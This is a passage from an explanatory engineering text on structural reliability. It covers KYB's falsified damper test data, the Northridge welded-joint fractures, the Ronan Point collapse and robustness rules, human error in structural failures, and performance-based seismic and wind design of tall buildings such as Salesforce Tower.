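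On 16 October 2018, Japan's land ministry announced that KYB and its subsidiary Kayaba System Machinery had sold oil dampers with false inspection data. The dampers work like a car's shock absorbers. Some limit how far a building slides on the rubber bearings that isolate it from the ground, and others reduce the shaking of the frame. Too little resistance lets the building move too far, and too much passes extra force into the structure.

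According to the ministry's notice, MLIT's *KYB（株）及びカヤバシステムマシナリー（株）が製造した免震・制振オイルダンパーの国土交通大臣認定等への不適合* (2018), a damper's force had to be within a set range of its specified value. The government's approval for isolation dampers typically allowed 15% either way, and customers' contracts often allowed 10%. When a damper fell outside the range, staff changed its recorded result to a value inside the range and shipped the damper. Executives said the subsidiary did this to avoid delays, according to Global Construction Review's *Japanese company faked earthquake-damper test data for 15 years*.

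The first count covered 986 buildings, including homes, hospitals, offices and government buildings, with dampers shipped between March 2000 and September 2018. In 128, the dampers breached the government approval, and in 282 they breached only the customer's contract. For the other 576, the companies could not yet say whether the dampers complied. The rewriting had thus hidden bad dampers and made it hard to identify good ones.

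The ministry learned of the problem from the companies' own report. The approval system had failed to expose it for up to 18 years, although every damper came with inspection data. An approval shows only that a design can perform as specified, so the ministry and the customers depended on the manufacturer's figures to tell whether each unit did.

At the companies' request, the original designers rechecked seven buildings, including the six where the dampers were furthest from their specified values. An outside body agreed that these buildings were not at risk of collapse in shaking at the top of Japan's intensity scale. This is good evidence that the structures had spare margin, but the designers needed the dampers' true values to check it.

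The ministry ordered the companies to explain the problem to owners, have every affected building checked by the end of the year with outside confirmation, and replace the dampers quickly. The companies said they would replace suspect dampers as well as those known to be bad. The ministry also required them to find the cause and make it impossible to rewrite test data. Until the ministry was satisfied with their quality control, an outside party had to witness the test of every damper they shipped. Other manufacturers with similar approvals had to report by the end of the year whether they had also rewritten test data.

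A week after the announcement, a second manufacturer, Kawakin, admitted altering data for dampers in 93 buildings, according to BusinessLIVE's *Another Japanese firm admits to falsifying data* (2018). Yamaguchi, reporting for the Associated Press, described the KYB case as one of a series of data scandals at Japanese carmakers, steelmakers and other manufacturers.

A partial factor gives only limited protection against false test reports. The member in the earlier examples has a mean strength of 300 kN and a β of 3.8. If its true mean strength were 15% lower and false reports hid this, β would fall to 2.7 and the failure probability would rise about fortyfold, to 1 in 330. The member would probably still stand for decades, so its performance would not reveal the fraud.

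Rules that allow a lower factor when test results show less scatter can make the damage from falsified results worse. Results that staff have rewritten to fit a tolerance show less scatter than the real product. If the true V is 0.15 but the reports show 0.10, a designer who uses Annex A with a bias of 1.1 will choose a factor of 1.23 instead of 1.43. By the same formula, β for that member is 2.5 instead of 3.8.

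Leaving out bad results has a similar effect, even if every reported figure is true. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten specimens with a mean of 40 and reports only the best five. If the true coefficient of variation is 0.10, the five will typically average about 43 and show very little scatter. A calculation using that scatter would give a characteristic strength of about 37, well above the true 33.4. CEN's minimum of 0.10 for the coefficient of variation brings the result back to 33. But if the true coefficient is 0.20, the minimum hardly helps, and the selected five give about 35 instead of 27. The formula for k corrects for having only five results but not for how they were selected, so a checker needs the original test plan and a record of every specimen.

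## Northridge and Ronan Point: failures the factors did not cover

Even unaltered test results can mislead engineers. From the 1960s, American laboratories tested a new welded joint for steel frames and published the results, including the failures. Engineers then used the joint with much larger beams than the laboratories had tested. The Northridge earthquake cracked many of these joints in Los Angeles on 17 January 1994.

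### A joint meant to bend

The joints belonged to moment frames, which resist sideways forces through stiff connections between beams and columns instead of diagonal braces or solid walls. In a severe earthquake, the beams should yield near their ends and bend permanently, absorbing energy without breaking. This capacity to deform without losing strength is called ductility. Because codes assumed it, designers could give a steel moment frame only a fraction of the strength it would need to withstand the design earthquake without yielding. The frame's safety therefore depended on how far its joints could bend, which a factor on strength does not measure.

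In the standard joint, welds connected the beam's top and bottom flanges (the horizontal plates of its I-shape) to the column, and bolts held the vertical web between them. Reis and Bonowitz, in *Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes*, trace how this joint entered the Uniform Building Code, the model code for the western United States. From 1988, the code let designers assume the standard joint was strong enough, but required them to design any other joint for 125% of the beam's bending strength. Engineers expected the standard joint to rotate by 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree, after the steel began to yield.

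At Northridge, many joints fractured at much smaller rotations, some while the frame was still essentially elastic. The cracks usually started at the bottom flange weld and sometimes ran into the column. No frame of this kind collapsed, and the fractures killed nobody. Many damaged buildings looked sound from outside, so inspectors had to strip away finishes and fireproofing to find the cracks.

Engineers first underestimated the damage and then exaggerated it, with some articles claiming 200 damaged buildings. By May 1998, the city had records of about 230 inspected buildings, 90 of them with no reported damage. Reis and Bonowitz put the number with verified damage at about 100. They also list 155 buildings where inspectors had examined enough joints to judge the damage. Of these, 65 had no damaged joints, and three had damage in more than half of the joints inspected.

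Many of the early reports had counted small weld flaws as earthquake damage. Paret and Attalla, in *Changing Perceptions of the Extent of Damage to Welded Steel Moment Frames*, separated the two by comparing frames that ran in different directions. The ground in the San Fernando Valley had moved mainly north and south, so the earthquake should have damaged north–south frames more. In 35 regular buildings there, inspectors had found fractures in 13.2% of the joints they examined in north–south frames and 4.7% in east–west frames. The small flaws were about equally common in both, at 17.2% and 20.8%, so they probably dated from construction.

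Excluding these flaws, the reports on 209 buildings listed 1,341 fractured joints out of 17,732 inspected, or 7.5%. Twenty-seven buildings had 90% of the fractures, so most buildings were in much better condition than engineers had feared in 1994. But the joint was supposed to yield without fracturing, and some of the damaged buildings had been shaken less than their designers had allowed for.

### Smaller beams, different welds and stronger steel

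Egor Popov, the leading Californian researcher on these joints, and a colleague published tests of 24 specimens in 1969, using beams 8 inches deep that weighed 20 pounds per foot. Most deformed well, but the researchers urged caution in applying the results to other sections. Later programmes used bigger beams, but none before 1994 went beyond 24 inches and 76 pounds per foot. Many of the beams with fractured joints at Northridge were 30 or 36 inches deep and weighed up to 300 pounds per foot.

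Size matters because the flanges of a deep beam have to stretch more than those of a shallow one when the beams turn through the same angle. Thick flanges also hold the middle of the weld so rigidly that the steel there can't easily yield. Early frames had stiff joints almost everywhere, but as labour became more expensive, designers used fewer of them and made the beams at the remaining joints larger.

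Even tests on small specimens had shown problems with the joints before the Northridge earthquake. In 1985, researchers tested eight half-size joints for a 47-storey building that was to have 36-inch beams. Only three rotated more than 0.02 radians and only two avoided a brittle failure, yet the researchers concluded that the tests had verified the design. In a study published a month before the earthquake, only one joint in eight reached a rotation of 0.015 radians. Popov later said with regret, "I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

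Researchers often blamed the worst test results on poor workmanship and discounted them, which had much the same effect as leaving them out of a report. After the Northridge earthquake, inspectors found that poor welding was widespread in real buildings too, so the bad specimens may have been the representative ones.

Builders had also switched to a faster welding method in the mid-1960s. Its most common welding wire had no specified notch toughness, which is the ability to stop a small flaw from growing into a crack. The welder often sat on top of the beam and had to interrupt each pass along the bottom flange where the web got in the way. These interruptions left defects in the middle of the weld, and a steel strip beneath the weld made them hard to see or detect with ultrasound.

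Finally, the steel was often stronger than specified. Beams sold to a minimum yield strength of 36,000 pounds per square inch often reached about 50,000. Suppose a beam of the specified strength yields when its flange pulls on the weld with 100 units of force, and the weld breaks at 125. The beam yields first, as intended. But a beam of the stronger steel doesn't yield until the force reaches 139 units, so the weld breaks first.

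The cautious assumption is weak steel when designing the beam but strong steel when designing the weld, because the beam's strength determines the load on the weld. In the European mill records described earlier, the mean yield strength of one common grade was 25% above its guaranteed minimum. With a coefficient of variation of 0.05, about 1 beam in 20 would be more than 35% above the minimum. This surplus helps to justify a partial factor of 1.0 for the beam, but it also increases the load on the weld, so one factor on steel strength can't allow for both effects.

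The joint's good reputation had little to do with its performance in earthquakes. Few modern frames of this type had been through severe shaking, and STRUCTURE magazine's *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames* describes how cursory inspections after the earthquakes of the 1980s strengthened engineers' confidence. One building beside San Francisco Bay showed minor cracks in its finishes after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, but nobody examined its frame until 1996, when inspectors found 107 damaged joints. The 1980 calibration had relied on decades of experience with ordinary buildings, but engineers had hardly any such experience with these frames.

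### From a prescribed joint to a tested one

The federal government funded a research programme under the SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of three engineering and research organisations. The programme's second phase included more than 120 full-scale tests. SAC concluded that the old joint was inherently prone to brittle fracture, because the highest stresses occurred where the connection was weakest. Designers also usually assumed that the web carried nearly all the vertical force, but the flanges and their welds carried a significant part of it. A wider collection of test results confirmed that joints with deeper beams could deform less before failing, and that tougher weld metal made the old joint perform much better.

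The rules changed before most of this research was complete. Los Angeles suspended use of the standard joint in August 1994, and an emergency amendment removed it from the Uniform Building Code in September. Designers then had to support each joint design with cyclic tests, in which a machine bends a specimen back and forth as an earthquake would.

This dealt with the mismatch between test specimens and buildings, but it made design slower and more expensive. Many of the first tests used 36-inch beams, so designers who relied on them had to use the same sizes. Some developers avoided steel frames because a failed test could mean redesigning the building.

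Reis and Bonowitz also criticise the eventual requirement for two or three matching tests, because it ignored reliability just as the earlier research had. A joint that fails one time in five would pass three tests out of three about half the time. Even after eight successes in a row, the failure rate could be as high as 31% at the usual 95% confidence level. A few tests can therefore show that a joint can work, but engineers also need to understand why it works before they can expect it to work reliably.

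One successful solution to come from this understanding was the "reduced beam section", in which fabricators trim the beam's flanges a short distance from the column. The beam yields at this narrower point before it can overload the weld. Weakening the beam there makes the frame safer, and no factor on the beam's strength would have produced this change.

### Ronan Point

At about 5.45 in the morning on 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in London, lit a match and ignited gas that had leaked from a faulty nut on the cooker's supply. The explosion blew out a load-bearing outer wall (Building, *What went wrong and why*, 1968). The floors and walls above lost their support and fell, and the debris brought down that corner of the block almost to the ground. London Museum's *Built to fail* gives the number of deaths as five, while *Ronan Point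 Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* (Pearson and Delatte, 2005) gives four.

Ronan Point's walls and floors were large concrete panels, with no separate frame. The housing minister told Parliament that the official inquiry had found the collapse "inherent in its design" and not due to faulty workmanship (Hansard, 1968). The local council had certified that the block met the by-laws. The inquiry wrote that the designers had been misled by a belief that a building which complied with the regulations and codes "must be deemed safe".

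A load factor could not have prevented the collapse, because it multiplies only the loads the designers considered, and they did not consider gas explosions. If engineers design a wall for a wind pressure of 1 kN/m², a factor of 1.5 raises this to 1.5 kN/m². The government later chose 34 kN/m² to represent a gas explosion. Covering the explosion by increasing the wind load would take a factor of 34 on every wall.

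The ordinary checks also assumed that the rest of the building was intact. Even with a high β for each panel under its normal loads, the corner would have collapsed once the wall beneath it was gone.

Leyendecker and Ellingwood (1977), in *Design to Reduce the Risk of Progressive Collapse*, separate the risk into two parts:

probability of failure = probability of the abnormal event × probability of failure if it happens

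In American data for 1970, there were about 18 gas explosions per million homes, of which 1.6 caused severe damage. At that rate, a block of 100 flats has a 0.8% chance of a severe explosion in 50 years. If any such explosion would bring down a corner, the chance of collapse is more than 100 times the failure probability that β = 3.8 allows for a single member.

### Ties, alternative paths and key elements

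The authorities cut off the gas in blocks that seemed vulnerable, which made an explosion less likely. New design rules aimed to make a collapse less likely if an explosion did happen. Engineers call a building robust if an accident does not cause damage out of proportion to the accident itself.

The simplest measure is steel ties that run continuously through the joints and hold walls and floors together, so that a damaged panel can hang from its neighbours. European recommendations published in 1967, the year before the collapse, included such ties to stop panel buildings from behaving like a house of cards. A panel building in Algeria that followed these principles lost several panels to a bomb and remained standing. This is only one case, but it shows that panel construction did not have to fail as Ronan Point did.

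To provide an alternative load path, the designer removes one wall or column from the calculation and checks that the rest of the structure can carry its load. Removing a column midway between two others doubles the span of the beam above. The bending moment in a simple beam grows with the square of its span, so the same load per metre produces four times the moment. An ordinary margin of 1.4 or 1.5 can't cover that increase, so the structure needs continuity or another way to carry the load.

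Where the structure can't survive the loss of a member, the designer makes that member, called a key element, strong enough to withstand the accident. The British rules require a key element to resist a pressure of 34 kN/m², so a wall panel 3 metres wide and 2.5 metres high would have to resist a sideways force of 255 kN, equal to the weight of about 26 tonnes.

Critics of the rules considered 34 kN/m² unjustified, because little was known about how buildings respond to a sudden blast, and pointed out that it might not protect against other accidents such as vehicle impacts. They also objected that an explosion could destroy more than one member. The Institution of Structural Engineers complained in *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969) that the government had taken the inquiry's evidence on explosions too literally. The amended regulations nevertheless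 applied to all new buildings of five storeys or more, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1970).

The alternative-path check does not depend on the pressure, which critics rightly called somewhat arbitrary, because engineers use the check to work out what happens after a member is lost, whatever the cause. Ronan Point was not a freak event either. Leyendecker and Ellingwood cite a survey of 110 collapses reported in an American engineering journal between 1968 and 1972, about 20% of which were progressive.

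The new Eurocode makes robustness a separate requirement. A note quoted in Formichi's slides says that, for most structures, following the Eurocodes is assumed to provide enough robustness. Extra measures apply when the relevant authority specifies them or the parties to a project agree on them. The details are still under discussion. *Support to the implementation, harmonization and further development of the Eurocodes* (André, Anghileri and colleagues, 2024) discusses weaknesses in the current provisions and proposes more detailed guidance on ties and alternative load paths.

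### Human error

Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and report that many studies attribute 60 to 90% of structural failures to human error. The range is wide partly because "human error" is a loose category. An investigator could blame the Northridge fractures on careless welders, on engineers who used untested sizes, or on the committee that approved the joint. Ren and colleagues complain that investigators of construction failures usually stop once they have found an error, without asking what made it likely, such as a tight budget for checking the design.

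Rare errors can account for most failures. Suppose the member with a mean strength of 300 kN and a β of 3.8 has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a mistake that reduces its strength by 30%. With the mistake, its β is 1.5 and it fails about 6 times in 100. The overall failure probability rises from 7 to about 70 in 100,000, and about 90% of the failures involve the mistake.

A larger margin helps with mistakes of this size. Making every member 10% stronger would cut the overall failure probability by about three-quarters. But if the mistake removes 60% of the strength, the member fails 91% of the time, and the extra 10% reduces this only to 83%. Ren and colleagues quote the Canadian engineer Allen's view that safety factors are "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". The calculation supports this for gross errors but not for moderate ones.

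Some researchers have tried to include errors in reliability calculations by treating them as extra scatter in strength or load. Others object that an error can change how the structure behaves, so that the original equation no longer describes it. At Northridge, poor welding lowered the strength of some joints, which extra scatter could represent. But engineers had also overlooked that the joints could fail by brittle fracture, and adding scatter to the equation for yielding would not have revealed this.

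The Eurocode deals with gross errors in its Annex B, which covers the quality of the design work, the checking of the design, the quality of construction, and inspection during construction. The annex is guidance for drafting national annexes, because its use depends on each country's legal system. It aims to find mistakes instead of adding material everywhere. In one model, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time. If checking finds half the errors in ten hours, it finds three-quarters in twenty and seven-eighths in thirty.

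Inspection would probably have caught some of the bad welds. Reis and Bonowitz describe a building in Oakland, still under construction during the 1989 earthquake, in which engineers found 28 cracked welds. One welder, whom the contractor had already fired, had reportedly made the vast majority of them, and nobody had inspected most of them. But a checker who compares a design with the code can't find a mistake in the code. Ronan Point had its certificate, and a careful independent checker in 1990 would have approved the standard welded joint.

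### Observed failures and calculated β

The number of buildings that actually collapse is not a reliable test of β. Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*, cites an estimate of less than 1 collapse per 100,000 buildings per year. CEN's one-year target β of 4.7 allows 1.3 failures per million members per year. If an office building had 500 members that just met this target and failed independently, about 1 such building in 1,500 would have a member fail each year, at least 65 times the estimated collapse rate.

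The comparison does not show that buildings are 65 times safer than intended, because a failed member seldom brings down a building, many members are stronger than they need to be, and members made from the same materials under the same loads do not fail independently. The observed rate also includes collapses from errors and explosions, which the calculation leaves out. If errors cause 60 to 90% of collapses, other causes account for at most 1 to 4 collapses per million buildings per year.

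The two figures also count different events. The Northridge inspectors found 1,341 fractured joints, but none of these buildings would have appeared in a register of collapses. A fair test of β would have to count every member that reached its limit state, including those with damage hidden behind fireproofing.

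## Tall buildings in earthquakes: proving performance in place of applying factors

American designers do not always have to use the prescribed factors. Under the International Building Code, officials must approve a different design if it is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in strength, safety and several other respects. *Performance-Based Seismic Design of Tall Buildings in the U.S.* (Moehle, 2008) describes how engineers on the West Coast used this clause during a boom in buildings more than 240 feet (73 metres) tall. Many of these buildings exceeded the code's height limits. *Seismic performance of reinforced concrete core wall buildings* (Tuna, Wallace and colleagues) gives the limit as 160 feet for a building that relies only on a concrete core (the walls around its lifts and stairs) to resist earthquakes.

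Clauses of this kind are much older than the boom. Modern Steel Construction's *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (2010) lists innovations that engineers used under such clauses before committees wrote rules for them, including high-strength bolts, bearings that isolate a building from the ground, and welded construction. The rules already prescribed the welded joint that cracked in the Northridge earthquake, so entry into the rules did not prove an innovation safe.

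### What counts as equivalent

For decades, no building code defined "equivalent". Designers had to decide for themselves, which sometimes prolonged approvals and exposed them to lawsuits. The 2010 edition of ASCE 7 added a performance-based procedure for any structure and any load. The engineer must show, by analysis, testing or both, that the structure is at least as reliable as one designed with the prescribed load and resistance factors. The local building authority must also approve the design.

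According to the standard's commentary, that level of reliability means a β of 3.0 for a member of an ordinary building, under any load except earthquakes, if the member would fail gradually and without bringing down others. This is the main target of 1980. The required β rises to 3.5 if the failure would be sudden or would spread, and to 4.0 if it would be sudden and would spread.

For earthquakes, the commentary instead limits the chance of failure in the maximum considered earthquake. Engineers generally define this as the level of shaking that a site has a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years, with a cap near active faults.

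| Risk category | Example | Chance of total or partial collapse | Chance of a failure that endangers individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Ordinary office building | 10% | 25% |
| III | Tower with more than 5,000 occupants | 6% | 15% |
| IV | Acute hospital | 3% | 10% |

These probabilities are for an earthquake that may never happen, so the overall risk is lower than they suggest. Suppose that shaking twice as strong is four times rarer, and that a building just meets the 10% limit. With a typical uncertainty about the shaking that would bring it down, its chance of collapse over 50 years is about 0.9%. That is still more than 100 times the 7 in 100,000 that CEN allows for one member under ordinary loads. ideCAD's *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST* describes the limits as notional values that express the committee's intent and have not been validated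 by experience or in-depth analysis.

### Salesforce Tower

Salesforce Tower in San Francisco has 61 storeys and is 1,070 feet tall. Its designers expected more than 5,000 occupants, which put it in category III. The prescribed rules would have required them to multiply the earthquake forces by 1.25. Klemencic (2017) argues in *Salesforce Tower* that this can make a building worse, because a stronger building resists more force instead of absorbing energy by yielding, which increases the shear in its walls and the load on its foundations. Klemencic's firm used performance-based design instead and aimed to cut the chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake from 10% to 6%.

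Such a project starts with a document that sets out the design criteria. Malley (2022), in *Peer Review in SE Practice*, calls it the project's de facto "code". It states the performance goals, the loads, every exception to the ordinary rules, and which members may yield. For this tower, the goals covered three levels of shaking:

- In shaking that recurs every 43 years on average, the structure should stay elastic.
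- In shaking two-thirds as strong as the maximum considered earthquake, it may suffer moderate damage.
- In the maximum considered earthquake, it should not collapse.

The engineers then selected two sets of 11 pairs of ground-motion records, which show how the ground accelerates during an earthquake. Each pair gives the motion in two horizontal directions. One set tested the tower's slowest way of swaying, and the other tested a faster one that also mattered for its response. The San Andreas fault is close, so ten of the 22 pairs included the strong pulses that can occur near a fault. The team adjusted the records for the soil and rock beneath the site.

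The engineers used a computer model to simulate the tower's response to all 22 earthquakes. Members in the model could crack and yield as the shaking continued, and the program tracked how the forces moved to other members. The engineers compared the results with limits on sideways movement between floors, strain and shear in the core walls, and rotation of the coupling beams, the short beams that join sections of the core. They typically multiplied the limits for an ordinary building by 0.8. This is the inverse of the code's 1.25, so it applies a margin of the same size to the building's response instead of its strength.

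Some results exceeded the limits, so the team adjusted the thickness of the core walls at the base and at the 50th floor, where the core steps back, until every result passed. The team also ran two full-scale load tests on the foundations, which are 42 concrete piers that reach as far as 310 feet below ground. The tests confirmed the friction the designers had assumed between the piers and the ground. They also confirmed that friction fell if the wet clay supporting each pier's hole had time to cake on its sides, so the contractor had to finish each pier within a time limit.

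Twenty-two simulations are too few to measure a 6% chance of collapse. If the true chance were 10%, 22 independent simulations would still produce no collapse about one time in ten, compared with about one time in four at 6%. The simulations also share one model, so they can't be used to detect errors in it. The case for 6% therefore depends mainly on the tighter limits. *The behavior of the Salesforce Tower, the tallest building in San Francisco* (2019) uses recordings of a magnitude 4.4 earthquake in January 2018, taken by sensors in the finished building, to determine how the tower vibrates. Recordings of such weak shaking can be used to check the model's stiffness but not its predictions of damage.

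### The review panel

San Francisco required an independent panel to review the design. Its four members were two practising engineers, a research professor, and an expert on soils and ground motion. *Guidelines for Performance-Based Seismic Design of Tall Buildings* (2017), from PEER, an earthquake research centre at Berkeley, explains how such panels work. The owner and designers help choose the members, but the building authority makes the final decision and instructs the panel. Members must have no conflict of interest.

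The panel reviews the design criteria first, then the ground motions, the computer model, the results and the drawings. It logs its comments, and the designer has to resolve each one to the panel's satisfaction. If they can't agree, the building authority decides or brings in other experts. Malley advises starting the review during conceptual design, because a late objection to the basic structural system can force a redesign. At the end, the panel reports to the authority on whether the design generally conforms to the agreed criteria, but the designer remains solely responsible for the design.

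PEER notes that review usually covers only earthquakes, although wind may govern much of a tall building's design, and that it generally excludes the building's ability to carry its own weight. Designs also change after review, sometimes during construction. The designer must report substantial changes, but the authority decides whether the panel sees them.

### ISO's three levels

The international standard ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), calls the partial factor format semi-probabilistic and the two more detailed levels above it reliability-based and risk-informed. Köhler recommends partial factors for usual structures, reliability-based design where the uncertainties are unusual, and risk-informed decisions where the consequences are also exceptional. Regulators prefer partial factors because rules with little detail apply to many structures.

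ASCE 7's clause sets a reliability-based requirement, but the check on Salesforce Tower was closer to the semi-probabilistic level. The engineers chose a level of shaking with a set rarity, much as a code sets a characteristic load, and compared the building's response with limits they had reduced by a fixed factor. A full reliability analysis would have varied the shaking, material strength and model error together to calculate the chance of collapse. Engineers who take the performance route therefore avoid some of the code's factors but still rely on agreed numbers.

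### The same building designed both ways

PEER's Tall Buildings Initiative commissioned designs for two versions of a 42-storey concrete building in Los Angeles, one with only a core to resist earthquakes and one with a core and a stiff frame around the edge. Engineering firms designed each version by the building code, ignoring its height limit for the core-only building, and again by PEER's guidelines with a more demanding performance goal. Tuna and colleagues then simulated each design with 15 pairs of ground motions at each of five levels of shaking.

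| Design | Construction cost per square foot | Median annual repair cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core only, by code | $326 | $326,000 |
| Core only, by performance | $332 | $282,000 |
| Core and frame, by code | $348 | $323,000 |
| Core and frame, by performance | $411 | $269,000 |

The performance-based designs cost 2% and 18% more to build, and 13% and 17% less to repair. For the building with a frame, the repair savings are far smaller than the extra construction cost. Even if it had only 100,000 square feet of floor, the extra $63 per square foot would come to $6.3 million, or 117 years of savings at $54,000 a year. But repair costs don't include deaths and lost use, and avoiding them might justify the expense.

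The performance-based designs had stronger walls and weaker coupling beams than the code-based designs, so their beams rotated more and protected the walls. But all the designs stayed within the limits on sideways movement in the maximum considered earthquake, including the core-only building that the code would have prohibited. *Seismic performance of reinforced concrete dual system buildings* (2016) also found only a modest difference between two designs with a core and frame, and excellent performance in both. These studies are good evidence that the code's detailed rules can work above its height limit, but weaker evidence that either kind of design is safe in absolute terms, because an error in the shared modelling methods would affect every design.

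### Wind in Austin

The trade magazine ENR reports that 321 West 6th Street, a 58-storey tower in Austin, Texas, was the first building to go through approval under a set of performance-based guidelines for wind. Klemencic's firm, MKA, also prepared a conventional design in case the new method failed. Compared with that design, the performance-based one cut the cost of the concrete structure by 5% and its embodied carbon (the emissions from producing its materials) by 6%. It made the three-foot core walls six inches thinner and used 350 tons less reinforcing steel.

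Conventional wind design keeps a structure elastic. The new method allows limited yielding in chosen members during a storm that recurs every 700 or 1,700 years, as earthquake design has long done. The engineers therefore had to simulate storms lasting hours, whereas earthquakes last seconds. Their first continuous analysis ran for a month. The method also required more detailed wind-tunnel tests and two outside reviewers, one for the structure and one for the wind.

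MKA says the construction savings were more than ten times the added design cost, but MKA produced both designs and promotes the method. The city also let the team use a wind speed of 108 miles per hour from a newer edition of ASCE 7, instead of the 115 in the edition then in force. Pressure rises with the square of wind speed, so this reduces the wind load by 12%. If the conventional design used 115, some of the saving came from the newer wind data rather than the performance method. MKA calls the design intentionally conservative and expects at least twice the savings on future towers, but one building isn't enough evidence for that forecast.

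### Code designs that failed a performance check

Researchers at NIST took buildings that satisfied the prescribed rules and checked them against ASCE 41, a performance-based standard written for assessing existing buildings. Speicher and Harris, in *The Long Road*, describe 24 steel buildings of 4, 8 and 16 storeys with four kinds of frame, and report that many of the buildings failed the check.

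All six moment frames, which resist earthquakes through stiff joints, failed at least one check under the simplest method of analysis, which is supposed to be conservative. Three failed under a more realistic method that pushes the model sideways until it yields. Four failed under full earthquake simulation, although it is the most realistic method and should have been the least conservative.

Speicher and Harris consider three explanations, including that the ground-motion records were too severe and that the limits on deformation were too strict. Choosing records that better matched the site helped, but some members still failed. Laboratories usually find the deformation limits by bending a specimen back and forth through ever larger movements, while a building near collapse tends to keep leaning further in one direction. Steel can often deform much more under a load in one direction than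 under a load that keeps reversing. The severe test procedure may therefore have underrated sound members, whereas tests on small beams before Northridge had overrated a joint.

The remaining explanation was that the prescribed rules had produced unsafe buildings. To test this, NIST needed a way to estimate the chance of collapse.

### FEMA P-695: from simulation to a fixed factor

The NIST team used FEMA P-695, a method for setting the factors in earthquake codes. The most important factor is the response modification coefficient, R. Ductile buildings can survive an earthquake even if they aren't strong enough to avoid damage, so the code divides the calculated elastic force by R. If R is 8, engineers design for one-eighth of that force. The right value depends on how well a type of structure deforms. ATC's *Project Overview* explains that each code update had added new structural systems,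 and that uncertainty about how they would perform had grown as a result.

Someone who wants the code to accept a new system proposes a value of R and a set of design rules. They use these to design a range of sample buildings, then simulate each one under many ground-motion records, increasing the shaking until the model collapses. The collapse margin ratio is the intensity of shaking at which half the records cause collapse, divided by the intensity of the maximum considered earthquake. For NIST's eight-storey moment frame, this ratio was about 2.0. An adjustment for the mix of frequencies in the records raised it to 3.22.

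The required ratio depends on how much is uncertain. If the shaking that causes collapse has a lognormal distribution, the ratio that holds the chance of collapse to 10% is

required ratio = e^(1.28 × uncertainty)

The uncertainty is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the level of shaking that causes collapse, and 1.28 is the β for a probability of 1 in 10. The moment frame's uncertainty was 0.53, so the formula gives a required ratio of 1.97, which matches the published 1.96 apart from rounding. The frame's ratio of 3.22 is 1.64 times the requirement, and by the same formula its chance of collapse is about 1.4%. Yet this frame had failed ASCE 41's simulation check. Speicher and Harris conclude that the moment frames met the code's goal and that the check was too conservative. They had not yet tested the other three kinds of frame this way.

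The uncertainty comes from differences between earthquakes and from the design rules, test data and computer model. ATC, which developed the method, explains that a system can have a smaller margin if it has more robust design rules, more comprehensive tests and more detailed models. Suppose that differences between earthquakes contribute 0.40 and the other three sources contribute 0.20 each. The total is √(0.40² + 3 × 0.20²) = 0.53, and the required ratio is 1.97. If the test data are poor and contribute 0.50 instead, the total rises to 0.70 and the required ratio to 2.45. The developer must then provide 24% more margin by lowering R or tightening the design rules, or pay for better tests.

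This penalty resembles the Eurocode's larger k for small samples, but k corrects only for the number of results. This method also penalises tests that are unlike the real structure and models that are crude. The size of the penalty still depends on judgement, because no formula can determine exactly how much uncertainty a weak test programme adds.

An independent panel reviews the simulations and the authority approves them. The value of R can then go into the code, where designers use it like any other fixed factor, so one difficult review serves every later building of that type. But the method does not cover the tallest towers. FEMA's *Erratum* (2010) limits it to buildings that take no more than 4.0 seconds to sway back and forth once, or roughly 20 to 40 storeys depending on the structure. The original report misprinted the limit as 0.4 seconds.

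Committees can also use P-695 to audit old factors. Kircher, Deierlein and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of the FEMA P-695 Methodology*, found that the structural systems already in the code met its collapse target, with certain exceptions. But FEMA's more recent *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* says that buildings in the places with the strongest shaking, where nearly 43 million Americans live, may comply with the code and still miss its performance criteria. So a fixed factor may be adequate on average but inadequate where the hazard is greatest, as the uniform snow factor was in places like Baltimore.

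### Factors or performance

The best argument for proving performance is that the prescribed calculation can miss how a particular building behaves. In a tall building with a concrete core, yielding limits the total overturning effect of an earthquake, but Moehle found that the shear in the walls kept rising as the shaking grew stronger. Engineers who scaled up the forces from a milder earthquake, or assumed the same pattern of force, could underestimate this shear. That error is dangerous because walls tend to fail suddenly in shear.

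Knowing that a building complies with the code also gives its owner little idea of how it will perform in an earthquake. Terzic, Gillengerten and colleagues (2020), in *FEMA P-58*, used 1,755 sample designs to represent the buildings that the code permits, and wrote that the performance of such buildings "is not uniquely defined". Steel moment frames, for instance, are often much stronger than the required minimum because designers have to make them stiff enough. An owner who wants a building to be usable after an earthquake needs an analysis that predicts damage, which a strength factor does not provide.

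However, the performance route depends heavily on the applicant's choices. Moehle reports that the calculated shear in one core wall had a standard deviation across ground motions of about 30% of its average, so designing for the average plus one standard deviation would require a wall about 30% stronger than designing for the average. Before written guidelines existed, designers also proposed strengths for the same wall that differed by a factor of up to 1.5. Together, these two choices could change the required wall by a factor of 1.95 for the same building, earthquakes and software. Guidelines have since narrowed the choice, for example by recommending that designers use the higher demand for sudden failures such as shear.

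A panel can catch a bad choice only if it has the necessary skills. PEER asks for expertise in ground motion, structural behaviour, simulation software and, where needed, laboratory testing. Few people have all of these, and those who do may know each other well. In Austin, the wind engineer and both reviewing firms had helped to write or review the guidelines for the new method. That made them well qualified to check whether the design followed the method, but less likely to doubt the method itself. Reviewers also start from the applicant's work, since PEER asks them to verify the designer's computer model but does not require them to build their own.

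Outsiders can check a fixed factor far more easily than a project-specific proof of performance. Anyone with the drawings and the code can recalculate the steel tie in a minute. To recheck Salesforce Tower, they would need the model, the 22 pairs of records and the reasons for each limit. PEER says the review documents should stay in the building department's files, and STRUCTURE magazine says the panel produces a letter to the city summarising its findings. Standard rules also make it easier to learn from failures. After Northridge, the authorities could withdraw one prescribed joint everywhere at once, whereas an error in one project's criteria may exist only in that building or in every building by the same firm.

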